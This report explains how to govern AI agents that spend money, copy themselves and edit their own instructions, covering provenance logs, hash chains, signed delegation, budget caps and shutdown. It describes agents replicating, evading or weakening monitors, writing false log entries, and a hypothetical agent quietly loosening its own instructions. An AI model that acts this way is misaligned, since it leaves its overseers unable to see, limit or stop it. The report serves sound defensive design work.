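# Provenance records, resource limits and tested shutdown for AI systems that acquire resources or copy themselves

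## Why systems that spend, copy and change themselves are harder to govern

Provenance records, resource limits and tested shutdown are three ways to keep an AI system under human direction once it can spend money, rent computers, rewrite its own instructions or start copies of itself. Most software oversight developed around a single program that ran on machines its owner had paid for and behaved as its last tested version did. People could watch that program, budget for it and switch it off. This kind of oversight is poorly suited to AI systems with these newer abilities. In this report, governability means the ability of accountable people to see, limit and stop what an AI system does, in time to matter.

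The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines control, a term close to governability, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Its glossary defines loss of control as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Governability is stricter than control because it also specifies who must have this ability (people who answer for the result) and by when.

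### Agents, weights and delegation

An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act through tools, accounts and networks. This software is called a harness, or "scaffolding" by many researchers. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the usual arrangement. The harness sends the model a text that states a goal and lists the available actions, and the model replies with the action it selects. The harness carries out that action, such as running a command or opening a web page, then adds the outcome to the text and sends it all back. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or someone ends the run.

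The model on its own produces only text. It acts on the world through the harness and the accounts and passwords the harness holds, so the harness, the cloud provider and the bank are natural places to put controls.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, and such a developer can cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, and cannot switch off other people's copies. (Open-weight is a looser category than open source, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, also concerns things like training data, code and the terms of use. For the question of who can stop a model, the weights are what counts.)

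An agent delegates when it hands a task, with some of its permissions, to another agent or copy. In three of the four agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the model could pass work to new subagents, each of which began with a fresh context containing only the text that came with the task. So a warning or stop order that reaches the first agent does not reach the agents it delegated to unless something passes it on.

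### A firm, 1,000 dollars and 24 hours

Suppose a manufacturing firm wants cheaper packaging, and its purchasing manager sets up an agent to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate. The agent may rent cloud machines, start copies of itself, edit its own instructions and email suppliers. It has 1,000 dollars and 24 hours. The model is open-weight, so each copy consists of the weights and harness on another rented machine, and no outside developer can turn it off for the firm.

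The job is legitimate, but the mandate is already vague in important ways. Does the 1,000 dollars cover the agent alone, or the agent and all its copies? If a copy starts in the twenty-third hour, does it stop an hour later or get its own 24 hours? May a copy start copies? A human contractor would probably ask. The agent might ask too, but if it guessed instead, even sensibly, the manager would be relying on that guess.

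### What each ability breaks

Resource acquisition, in which an AI system obtains money, computing power, accounts or access, removes the fixed budget. An ordinary program runs on the machine its owner bought, and the finance department knows the cost beforehand. Cloud providers supply servers on demand, so an agent that can pay for them can add hardware in the middle of a job. If it can also earn money, its spending is no longer limited to a fixed sum. Many resources also never appear as spending, such as a free trial account, a password that a colleague pastes into a message, or a supplier's offer of 60 days' credit. The firm's agent could stay under 1,000 dollars on the company card and still commit the firm to an order worth 40,000 dollars.

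Self-modification is when a system changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights. Testing software before release makes sense because the program tested is the one that later runs, but a system that modifies itself may no longer match what was tested. Retraining weights takes serious hardware, whereas editing an instruction file takes a moment and doesn't change the software's version number. Suppose the firm's agent starts with the instruction "get three quotes for each item" and, after some slow replies, changes "three" to "one". The edit may be reasonable, but the manager approved a different agent from the one now running, and she may never find out unless something logged the change.

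This worry predates today's agents. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019), a federal advisory committee's advice to the US military, listed a system's ability to modify itself among the kinds of failure designers should map in advance. It also warned that traditional test methods are insufficient for some machine-learning systems, including those that keep learning after deployment.

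A system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights and harness, on another machine. After that, no one can switch it off from a single place, because ending the process on one machine leaves the other copies running. Self-replication takes fairly ordinary skills, so the ability is hard to leave out of a product. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a system that can write better code might also write code to replicate itself. Copies can also delegate tasks and edit their own instructions, so after some hours a firm may have many agents that share an origin but behave differently. An agent's lineage is the family tree of its versions, copies and delegated agents.

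The fourth ability is acting externally, by sending messages, placing orders, moving money or altering other people's records. Ordinary oversight assumes that someone can undo a program's effects, for instance by restoring a backup. Shutting down an agent doesn't reverse what it has done outside the firm's own machines. If a supplier has read the agent's email and started cutting cardboard, the firm has a dispute with the supplier even if the agent no longer exists.

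One answer is to have a person approve each such action first. Kinniment and colleagues did this for many of the actions with side effects in their tests, and generally asked overseers to intercept messages to real people. This works in a short test with a few agents. The Defense Innovation Board doubted that it could work in general, because the scale of interactions, the time and the cost mean people cannot be "in the loop" at every moment. The firm has the same problem on a small scale, since an agent saves the manager little time if she has to approve its every email.

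### Where the terms come from

"Governable" entered this discussion through the US military. In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board proposed that the Department of Defense build AI systems that can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show unintended escalatory or other behaviour once deployed. The proposal did not require a guaranteed off switch, and the Board explained why in a footnote. It thought the military should discuss whether to design AI systems that people can disable completely. But the military might already use other systems that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI could constrain it. The Board also called concerns about systems that learn to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

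The U.S. Department of Defense adopted a version of the idea in February 2020. The last of the five principles in its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, "Governable", includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The adopted text dropped the words "human or automated". In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's AI centre, says "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems.

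That November, an article from NATO (2020) also linked a principle of governability to the technical ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. NATO's 2021 strategy made "Governability" one of six principles for its members' military AI. The wording adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of the steps an application must allow. NATO kept all six principles in its revised strategy, which says that the allies' testing facilities need to be able to determine whether applications comply with them.

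The term's standing is less clear in Washington. The U.S. Department of Defense updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023 and required consistency with the 2020 principles. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the AI strategy that the Pentagon issued three years later does not mention ethical use of AI, though it does not explicitly rescind the older preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

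The larger problem with these texts here is that they assume a deployed system that someone can identify. The American principle that AI be "traceable" leans the same way, since it covers the methods, data sources and design documents used to create a system. The Defense Innovation Board also wanted logs of which people had access to a system, with what authority and for what purpose. Those logs would be close to half of what the packaging firm needs. Neither the American nor the NATO list of principles mentions copies.

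The vocabulary for copies came from people who test AI models. Kinniment and colleagues worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, the forerunner of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. They called their subject "autonomous replication and adaptation". On their definition a system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

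- earn an income, whether by honest freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up its weights and harness on fresh machines, and make itself better;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The team deliberately left escape off the list. A system can meet the definition without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control, because the team wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. An open-weight model's weights are already public on the day of release.

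The team was concerned as much about measurement as about danger. Testers can usually estimate an upper limit on what a system could do by observing one instance for a limited time. Once a system can multiply outside human control, they have to consider what it might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which may be spending money to make more copies, run faster or train more capable successors.

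Worms have copied themselves across networks for decades, web services add and drop rented machines as traffic changes, and programs install their own updates. Much of the machinery that engineers built for these cases (quotas, signed releases, access logs) carries over to agents. But agents are harder to predict. A scaling rule or a simple worm follows a method that its author wrote down, so a defender who has learned the method knows roughly what comes next. Defenders lose that advantage when an agent can change its approach after a failure, which is the last item on the 2023 list.

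### Why a record, a limit and a stop need one another

Governing these systems requires ways to see what they do, limit what they use and stop them. A provenance record is a log showing which agent took an action, on whose authority, and which earlier version or copy that agent came from. A resource limit is a cap on spending, computing, copies or running time that something outside the system enforces. A shutdown path includes every step from the decision to stop a system to confirmation that all its processes, permissions and pending actions have ended. People test this path with a shutdown drill, in which they order an agent to stop and someone independently checks that it and its delegates did.

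Some arithmetic on the packaging firm shows how little any one of these achieves alone. Suppose a rented machine costs two dollars an hour and, as a deliberately bad case, every copy starts one more copy each hour. One machine runs in the first hour, two in the second, four in the third:

| Hour | Machines running | Total spent by the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 dollars |
| 3 | 4 | 14 dollars |
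| 6 | 32 | 126 dollars |
| 8 | 128 | 510 dollars |
| 9 | 256 | 1,022 dollars |

The budget runs out just before the end of the ninth hour. An alarm set at half the budget would sound near the end of the eighth, when 128 machines would already be running. A spending cap alone is a poor guide to how many machines someone will have to shut down.

Suppose that in the sixth hour the manager reads an angry reply from a supplier and decides to shut down every copy. She needs a list of them. Her cloud bill shows 32 machines if every copy has stayed in the firm's account, but it doesn't show which copy made which offer or whether any copy has opened an account elsewhere. Shutting down 32 machines by hand at two minutes each would take her 64 minutes, and during that time the copies she hasn't reached would keep making new ones that aren't on her list.

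If the cloud provider had enforced a cap of ten copies, she would have had ten entries to work through, which would have taken twenty minutes, and no new copies would have appeared in the meantime. The cap would not have corrected any bad offers, but it would have given her time to act. The cap in turn depends on the record, because a cap on a family of agents works only if whatever enforces it can tell which agents belong to the family. Otherwise, ten copies that each stay within a limit of 1,000 dollars can spend 10,000 dollars between them.

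Suppose instead that she does nothing and lets the money run out. The provider may well cut off the rented machines for non-payment, but a copy on a free account would keep running, and every open offer in a supplier's inbox would stay open. To stop these too, her shutdown procedure must withdraw offers and cancel passwords as well as kill processes. She can learn whether it does, and whether her list was complete, only by trying it and having somebody look for what is still running.

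Shutting down an AI agent, however well rehearsed, cannot stop an order that a supplier has already begun to fill, and the provenance record can only show whose mistake it was. For actions like this, a limit must already be in place on what the agent may commit to before a person has reviewed it.

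## Design reasoning: what a provenance record must contain

The manager of the packaging firm needed a list of her agent's copies, and her cloud bill gave her only a count. With a useful provenance record, someone who wasn't there can start from any one action, work back to the person who allowed it, and then work forward to everything still running. Each entry needs eight facts to make this possible:

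- the agent that acted, meaning one particular running copy;
- its parent, the agent that started it;
- its version, covering instructions, memory, code and weights;
- the person on whose authority it acted;
- the permission it used;
- the action and its target (which supplier, which machine, which file);
- the resources it spent, including money it promised but hasn't yet paid;
- the time.

The record should identify a version by its contents, since the software's version number doesn't reflect edits to the instructions. Otherwise, an agent's capabilities can change while its level of trust and authorisation stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

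Parent links turn the list of entries into a lineage. Every agent except the original has exactly one parent, so a reader can trace an agent's ancestors by following the parent field from entry to entry. To find its descendants, the reader searches for every agent that lists it as the parent, then searches for the children of those agents, and repeats this until a search finds no new agents.

### One morning's log

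Suppose the manager grants the agent, buyer-0, a permission called M-1 at nine in the morning. It covers renting machines, starting copies, editing instructions and emailing suppliers. The agent starts two copies and passes each of them part of M-1, as permissions D-1 and D-2. (How the 1,000 dollars should divide between them is a question about limits.)

| Entry | Time | Agent (parent) | Version | Permission (person) | Action | Cost |
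|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | buyer-0 (none) | v1 | M-1 (manager) | Starts work | 0 |
| 2 | 09:10 | buyer-0 (none) | v1 | M-1 (manager) | Starts buyer-1, grants D-1 | 2 dollars an hour |
| 3 | 09:15 | buyer-0 (none) | v1 | M-1 (manager) | Starts buyer-2, grants D-2 | 2 dollars an hour |
| 4 | 10:05 | buyer-2 (buyer-0) | v1, then v2 | D-2 (manager) | Changes "three quotes" to "one quote" in its own instructions | 0 |
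| 5 | 10:20 | buyer-2 (buyer-0) | v2 | D-2 (manager) | Emails Supplier K to accept its quote | 600 dollars promised |
| 6 | 10:40 | buyer-1 (buyer-0) | v1 | D-1 (manager) | Finishes, and its machine shuts down | 0 |

At 10:45 Supplier K rings to confirm an order the manager has never heard of. Entry 5 lists buyer-2 as the sender of the email to Supplier K and D-2 as the permission it used. Entry 3 shows that buyer-0 created D-2 from M-1, which came from the manager. So she authorised the email in the sense that she gave out a permission to email suppliers and it reached buyer-2 in two steps, but she never authorised taking the first quote that came in. Entry 4 shows that buyer-2 added that by rewriting its own instruction fifteen minutes before it wrote to Supplier K. Without the version field and the entry for the edit, she would probably have blamed the wording of her own instructions.

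To end the whole job, she searches for children of buyer-0 and finds buyer-1 and buyer-2, neither of which has children. Buyer-1 has already finished, so she must stop buyer-0 and buyer-2. If she only wants to stop agents that accept a single quote, she needs to stop only buyer-2. If buyer-2 had started a copy at 10:10, that copy would have the edited instructions and would also have to stop, whereas a copy started at 10:00 would still be asking for three quotes.

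### Hash chains, signatures and who writes the log

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. This rule depends on the software that enforces it, and usually someone has administrator access and could get around it. So engineers add a way to detect alterations afterwards.

They use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and a text with one comma changed gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. The chain works like this:

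1. The log software computes the hash of entry 1.
2. It copies that hash into entry 2, then computes the hash of entry 2 with the copied hash included.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so the newest hash depends on the whole history.
4. An auditor recomputes the hashes from entry 1 onwards and compares the result with the newest hash on file.

A toy version fits on the back of an envelope. Let the entries be the numbers 12, 30 and 45, and let each hash be the remainder after dividing by 97, where the number divided is ten times the previous hash plus the new entry. The hashes are 12, 53 and 90. If someone later changes the 30 to 20, they become 12, 43 and 87, and the final value no longer matches. (The toy is easy to cheat, since an entry of 127 gives the same hash as 30. SHA-256 exists to prevent exactly this.)

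A forger who controls the entire log can still change an entry and recompute every hash after it. To guard against this, the log software regularly adds a digital signature to the newest hash, using a private key, and sends the signed hash to someone outside the firm, such as an auditor. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger now needs the private key, and even then the altered log will contradict the hash the auditor already holds. The deposited hash also reveals whether someone has cut off the end of the log, except for entries written since the last deposit. If the software deposits a hash every minute, someone can remove at most a minute of history unnoticed.

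None of this helps if the agent writes the log. An agent that holds the signing key can write a false entry the first time, or leave one out, and the chain will preserve the false record. Even without intending to deceive, the agent may crash before it writes an entry, or describe an email as a "request for information" when the supplier could fairly read it as an order. If a copy inherits the key, nobody can tell the copy's entries from the original's.

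The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that firms should keep records out of an agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors before, and should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim. The component that carries out an action is better placed to record it than the agent is. For example, the mail gateway can log an email, the cloud account a new machine and the payment service a payment. The agent may attach its reasons, as long as the record marks them as the agent's own.

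### Which agent, and on whose behalf

The gateway can record only the name it is given, so if the agent has borrowed the manager's login, the entry will name the manager. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system without showing whether the employee or an agent did it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) and would give every agent its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, the agent could do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the log would record both names.

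Thakker would let an agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, run under its own identity alone. This makes sense for access, but a governable system also needs a person who is responsible for the agent, so the record should still name one.

Copies make naming harder. Buyer-0, buyer-1 and buyer-2 are the same software, so an identifier for the software would give all three the same name. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, reports that this came up at a recent meeting of the engineers who write internet standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), she writes that the standards community has not always been precise about the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The manager needs to identify the instance to know what to stop. It is less obvious whether a given supplier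 also needs to identify it.

Authenticated delegation ties these identities to the permissions. The manager signs M-1, which names buyer-0's public key. Buyer-0 signs D-2, which names buyer-2's public key and lists a narrower set of permissions. When buyer-2 asks the gateway to send an email, it presents both documents and signs the request. The gateway checks all three signatures and confirms that D-2 grants no permission missing from M-1. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* proposes such a chain, in which every link is signed, narrows the permissions and leads back to a person's pseudonym.

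A chain of signatures still fails if another process gets buyer-2's key. Thakker's remedy for stolen credentials is to tie each one to the machine that requested it, so a leaked copy is useless elsewhere. The firm's suppliers also can't check any of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* points out that people can log in across company boundaries because companies agreed on protocols for it years ago, and that no such protocol has been adopted for agents.

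The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to fill this gap. It first asked, in a draft concept paper of February 2026, what information should define an agent's identity and whether that identity should last or exist only for one task (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and should be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter.

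These tenets are close to the requirements drawn from the packaging example. But they are a starting blueprint on a NIST blog, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. A practice guide with worked implementations is still to come.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

The manager's log may lack the most important thing that buyer-2 did, even if every hash matches and every signature is valid. If buyer-2 messaged a supplier through a website's contact form, and the firm logs only email, the log has no entry for that message. The hash chain still correctly links the entries before and after the message, and numbering the entries wouldn't reveal a gap, because only logged actions get numbers.

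*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the same point formally. Its model lists eight kinds of channel through which an AI system can have effects: the network, shared files, running commands, money, deploying software, communication, starting new agents, and connecting them. The paper adds that leaving a channel off the list invalidates any claim that the record is complete. Even if a firm proves that its log covers every channel on its list, it can't prove from the log that the list is complete.

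Other people's records offer a partial check. If the bank shows three payments and the log shows two, the log is incomplete. The Mitiga co-founder recommends the receiving system's own log because the agent doesn't write it. He also criticises the incident-response practices that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October, because the monitoring layers they name omit accounts and access tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* suggests giving a test agent some harmless simulated tasks and checking independently that the logs captured them, so that the number of actions to look for is known. But outside records help only if the manager knows who holds them, and a test covers only the channels its designer thought of.

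### The strong governability criterion

Romanchuk and Bondar would prevent missing entries by blocking any action that has not been logged. Under the criterion they proposed in March 2026, an AI system is "strongly governable" only if every external effect passes through a checkpoint that nothing can bypass. The checkpoint must decide whether to allow, reject or quarantine the action, and commit that decision to the log, before the action takes effect. An auditor must later be able to reach the same decision from the same rules and recorded context. If any of these conditions fails for a class of effects, the system is not strongly governable.

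For the email in entry 5, the gateway would look up the rule (say, that copies may accept quotes of up to $1,000), write "allowed" in the log, and send the email. An auditor who later applied that rule to the recorded email should also get "allowed". This replay recovers the checkpoint's decision but not why the model wrote the email, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of an external effect includes changes that leave the outside world untouched but increase what the system could do later, such as adding a tool, starting a copy or loosening the rules. In the paper's example, an agent installs a payment connector and a credential for deploying software, but makes no outside call. A log of outward actions would not show the installation. Under the definition, it needs a decision and an entry of its own, as do the two copies in the packaging log. This seems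 right, since the manager's best chance to prevent a bad order comes before the agent can place it.

The paper also argues for putting the checkpoint at the boundary instead of trying to read the system's internal state. An observer who receives R bits per step can distinguish at most 2^(Rt) histories after t steps. If the number of possible internal states grows faster, say as 2^((R+δ)t) with δ > 0, some different states must look identical from outside. With R = 1, δ = 0.5 and ten steps, there are 1,024 distinguishable histories and 32,768 internal states, an average of 32 states per history. The argument depends on that rate of growth, and the paper acknowledges that the problem may weaken where growth is bounded or oversight keeps pace.

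Part of the criterion requires the decision, the log entry and the effect to happen as a single indivisible step. The firm can't arrange that with a mail server that belongs to Supplier K, but it can write the log entry before sending the email. A crash between the two would then leave an entry for an email that was never sent, which the manager can discover by looking for the email. This is better than sending the email first, because a crash could then leave the supplier with an email that isn't in the log.

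### Once the weights have left

Romanchuk and Bondar offer a test for whether a system can still meet this criterion when its weights are on someone else's machines. Under their test, a component counts as inside an organisation only if the organisation can govern it by policy, halt it or revoke its authority, and guarantee a record of its effects.

A rented machine can meet all three conditions, so the physical location of the weights doesn't by itself determine whether a system passes. The conditions hold if the packaging firm runs buyer-1 in its own cloud account, can shut the machine down and routes all its traffic through the gateway, provided the cloud provider's controls work.

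A copy on a machine that the firm doesn't control fails all three. Its emails don't pass through the gateway, and the firm can't halt it or guarantee a record of what it does. The paper has an intermediate category for components that an organisation reaches through its checkpoint but can't fully stop, which would cover a vendor-hosted model. A copy that acts without the checkpoint doesn't fit that category either.

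The firm could reply that the stray copy is no longer part of its system, so the system remains strongly governable. This fits the definitions but doesn't help a supplier who is getting the copy's emails. A better reply is that the copy lacks valid signed permissions, so services that check delegation chains would reject it. That would limit the damage, but only at services that check, and most can't yet do so across company boundaries. The copy's new host may also keep good logs and be able to stop it, but then the host has control and the firm has to ask it for the logs or a shutdown.

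The criterion is therefore most useful until the model's weights are copied out. Copying them out is itself an external effect, so the checkpoint must decide whether to allow it and must log it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the October practices similarly call for strict network allowlists that route traffic through a monitored gateway, and that they single out copied weights and unmonitored running of a model as channels of particular concern. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so a checkpoint cannot keep them from getting out. A firm can make its own deployment of such a model strongly governable, but no one can do this for the model itself.

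### Logging changes to the agent itself

The criterion also has a gap that affects this case. When buyer-2 changed "three quotes" to "one quote", it gained no tool, permission or copy, and the firm's rules stayed the same. On a plain reading of Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions, that edit is an internal change and needs no entry, even though it led directly to the email that the manager is now trying to explain.

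In June, Hatta (2026) proposed a record for such changes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, meant for future systems capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication. The developer would keep an append-only, signed log of every self-modification, including each intermediate version of the weights, each change the system made to its training code, and each dataset it generated or selected for its own use. Hatta compares this to Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Those logs are useful largely because outsiders watch them, and a site's owner can spot a certificate that someone else obtained in its name. Hatta doesn't specify who should sign the log, but the signer can't be the system modifying itself, for the reasons that rule out an agent writing its own log.

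Recording a change to an instruction file takes little storage or effort. The firm stores the old text, the new text and a hash of each, and the manager can read the difference in seconds. But the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, so fifty versions take up a hundred. The log needs only a 32-byte hash per version, but a hash is of little use if nobody kept the file it identifies. A person also learns little from comparing two versions of the weights directly, because each is an enormous list of numbers.

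Hatta proposes making each change repeatable. If a third party can run the logged training step on the logged data and get identical weights, the log accurately records how those weights were produced, though this doesn't show whether the change was a good idea. A system that rewrites its own training code must also keep the new code repeatable, which is harder. Hatta calls this an open research problem and doubts that any proposed design solves it. He also considers full reproducibility for a trillion-parameter model too expensive for most developers at 2026 prices, and would start with small models and let outsiders rebuild only samples of the training history.

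### Costs in volume, reviewers' time and privacy

Ordinary action logs cost little to store but take a long time to read. If every copy kept starting another, the packaging firm would have 256 machines in its ninth hour. If each machine acted every ten seconds, together they would produce 92,160 log entries an hour. At 500 bytes each, the entries would take up only about 46 megabytes, but a reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need 128 hours to read them.

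Asking a person to approve actions as they happen is limited by the same shortage of attention. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, warned of "consent exhaustion" at a conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST made a similar argument in an August post. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, frequent requests lead people to approve by reflex, which can weaken accountability. In a log of reflexive approvals, every entry would name a person who had given the action very little thought.

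So people should read most entries only when they have a question, and the system should alert them only to new copies, new permissions, edited instructions and large commitments. Even these alerts can become too numerous. Romanchuk and Bondar deliberately define expansion broadly enough to include some harmless reconfigurations, and leave the operator to filter them out. The operator has to filter out enough for the reviewer to keep up, without also hiding changes like buyer-2's edit.

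Unread entries are useful only if they still exist when someone needs to check them. The Mitiga co-founder, arguing for longer retention, cites Anthropic's disclosure that a false tip one of its models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days. A firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the entries about the tip before anyone discovered it.

Keeping more for longer makes the privacy problem worse. A browsing history shows that someone looked at several airlines. Flanagan points out that an agent's instructions might also reveal that this person has a medical condition, can't spend more than a certain amount, and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. She worries most about identifiers that let separate services link one person's activities together. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by an identity company of that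 name, the speakers observe that an agent which shows the same key everywhere lets websites track the people it serves. A central register of agents avoids some of the confusion over who is acting, but its operator then sees every booking. (Indicio sells an alternative to both.)

Some of this is avoidable. As Flanagan notes, a service can establish that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. The supplier could receive a valid permission under a pseudonym, while the firm keeps the manager's name in case of a dispute. The firm can also keep the text of emails outside the hash chain and log only a hash of each, computed with a random string so that nobody can work out a short message by guessing. It can then delete an email and its random string after a year without breaking the chain. The entry will still prove that buyer-2 wrote to Supplier K at 10:20, but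 no one will be able to check what the email promised.

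## Design reasoning: limits on money, computing and copies

The manager can see in her log that buyer-2 promised Supplier K 600 dollars, but by then the supplier has the email. A limit has to take effect before the email is sent, and the agent must not be able to raise it. Writing "spend no more than 1,000 dollars" into the agent's instructions isn't enough, because an agent that can edit its instructions can change that line. Even an agent that leaves the line alone may overspend. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and model providers bill by the token.) The paper still recommends telling agents their budgets, because this helps them plan, but it relies on an outside monitor to halt an agent that goes over.

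### What to cap, and where

Ye and Tan list tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, processor time and dollars as things a budget can cover. An agent that copies itself also needs caps on the number of copies and on the depth of delegation, meaning how many steps an agent may be from the original. For the packaging firm, the caps might look like this:

| Cap | Example | Who can enforce it | What gets past it |
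|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,000 dollars in all | Bank or card issuer | Promises to pay later |
| Computing | 20 rented machines | Cloud provider, through a quota | Machines from another provider |
| Copies | 10 running at once | Whoever issues the agents' identities | Copies that use another agent's identity |
| Depth | Copies may not start copies | Whoever issues permissions | One agent that starts hundreds of copies |
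| Running time | 24 hours from the original's start | Whoever issues passwords and keys that expire | Orders that suppliers have already accepted |
| Outgoing actions | 50 emails and three orders a day | Mail or network gateway | One very bad order |

A card limit doesn't cover purchases on credit, so the gateway also has to add up the value of the offers it lets through.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compares the places where a firm can cap its use of AI models. The model's provider can limit the length of each reply on its own servers, where customers' code can't get around the limit, but this doesn't cap the total cost of many replies. A cloud account can cut off service when total spending passes a threshold, as Amazon's Bedrock does, but Bedrock can't give separate budgets to agents working in the same session or add up spending across providers. The firm could do both with a proxy,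 a server that relays every call to a model, as long as the agents can't reach a model any other way.

Gateways can also monitor for odd patterns. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests looking for sudden spikes in the rate of calls, unusually large transfers of data, and repeated refusals. Alerts are useful, but a person still has to read them, whereas a cap of 50 emails blocks the fifty-first even when nobody is watching.

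Hardware is the lowest level at which to set a limit. NVIDIA advertises a product called Sentry, launched on 28 September, that enforces a security boundary from its BlueField-4 processors, which are built into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. Because these processors are separate, an agent could take over a machine's main software without gaining control of them. So far, these claims come only from NVIDIA. Sentry also can't limit an agent on a rented machine that lacks the chip, or track how much money an agent spends.

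A monitor can count the tokens a call used only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't undo the last one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Khan's program reserves a cautious estimate of each call's cost beforehand and blocks the call if the budget can't cover it. After the call, it returns the unspent part to the budget. This works less well for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because a cap on the visible reply doesn't limit the cost of the reasoning.

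### Why a cap on each agent fails

Suppose every agent may spend 100 dollars and start two copies. The original starts two, those start four, and after five generations of copies the family has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 members, which can spend a total of 6,300 dollars without any of them exceeding its limit. In general, if each agent starts k copies, the family has (k^(g+1) − 1)/(k − 1) members after g generations. With k = 2 and ten generations, that is 2,047 agents and 204,700 dollars.

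Lowering the spending cap on each copy only delays the growth in total spending. If each system starts two copies and can spend $10, the original and five generations of copies (63 systems) can spend $630, and by the ninth generation the total is $10,230. Separate time limits also add up. If each copy gets its own 24 hours and starts its successor at the very end, the fifth generation stops 144 hours after the original began. All copies should therefore share the original's deadline, so that a copy started at hour 23 stops an hour later. Limiting the number of generations doesn't limit the total number of copies either, since an original that starts 62 copies directly also produces a family of 63.

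Permissions can also add up to something nobody approved. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two branches of a family of agents, one that keeps the right to read sensitive data and one that keeps the right to send data outside. Each right is harmless alone, but if buyer-1 can open the firm's file of rival quotes and buyer-2 can email suppliers, the pair can leak the quotes as soon as they exchange messages.

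### One budget, divided

The alternative is a single budget for the whole family, which copying divides but doesn't increase. Ye and Tan state this as a conservation law, under which the budgets that an agent hands to its delegates may not total more than its own. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent for surprises and splitting the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or by request. If 100 of the 1,000 dollars were held back and the rest split equally, the firm's agent and its two copies would get 300 dollars each. If the family grew to 63 and split the full 1,000 equally, each member would get less than 16 dollars.

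Ye and Tan ran 50 trials with three agents working in a fixed order, and the allocations never exceeded the total. We would expect this result, because the software checks the sum before it hands out a budget and the agents weren't trying to get around that check.

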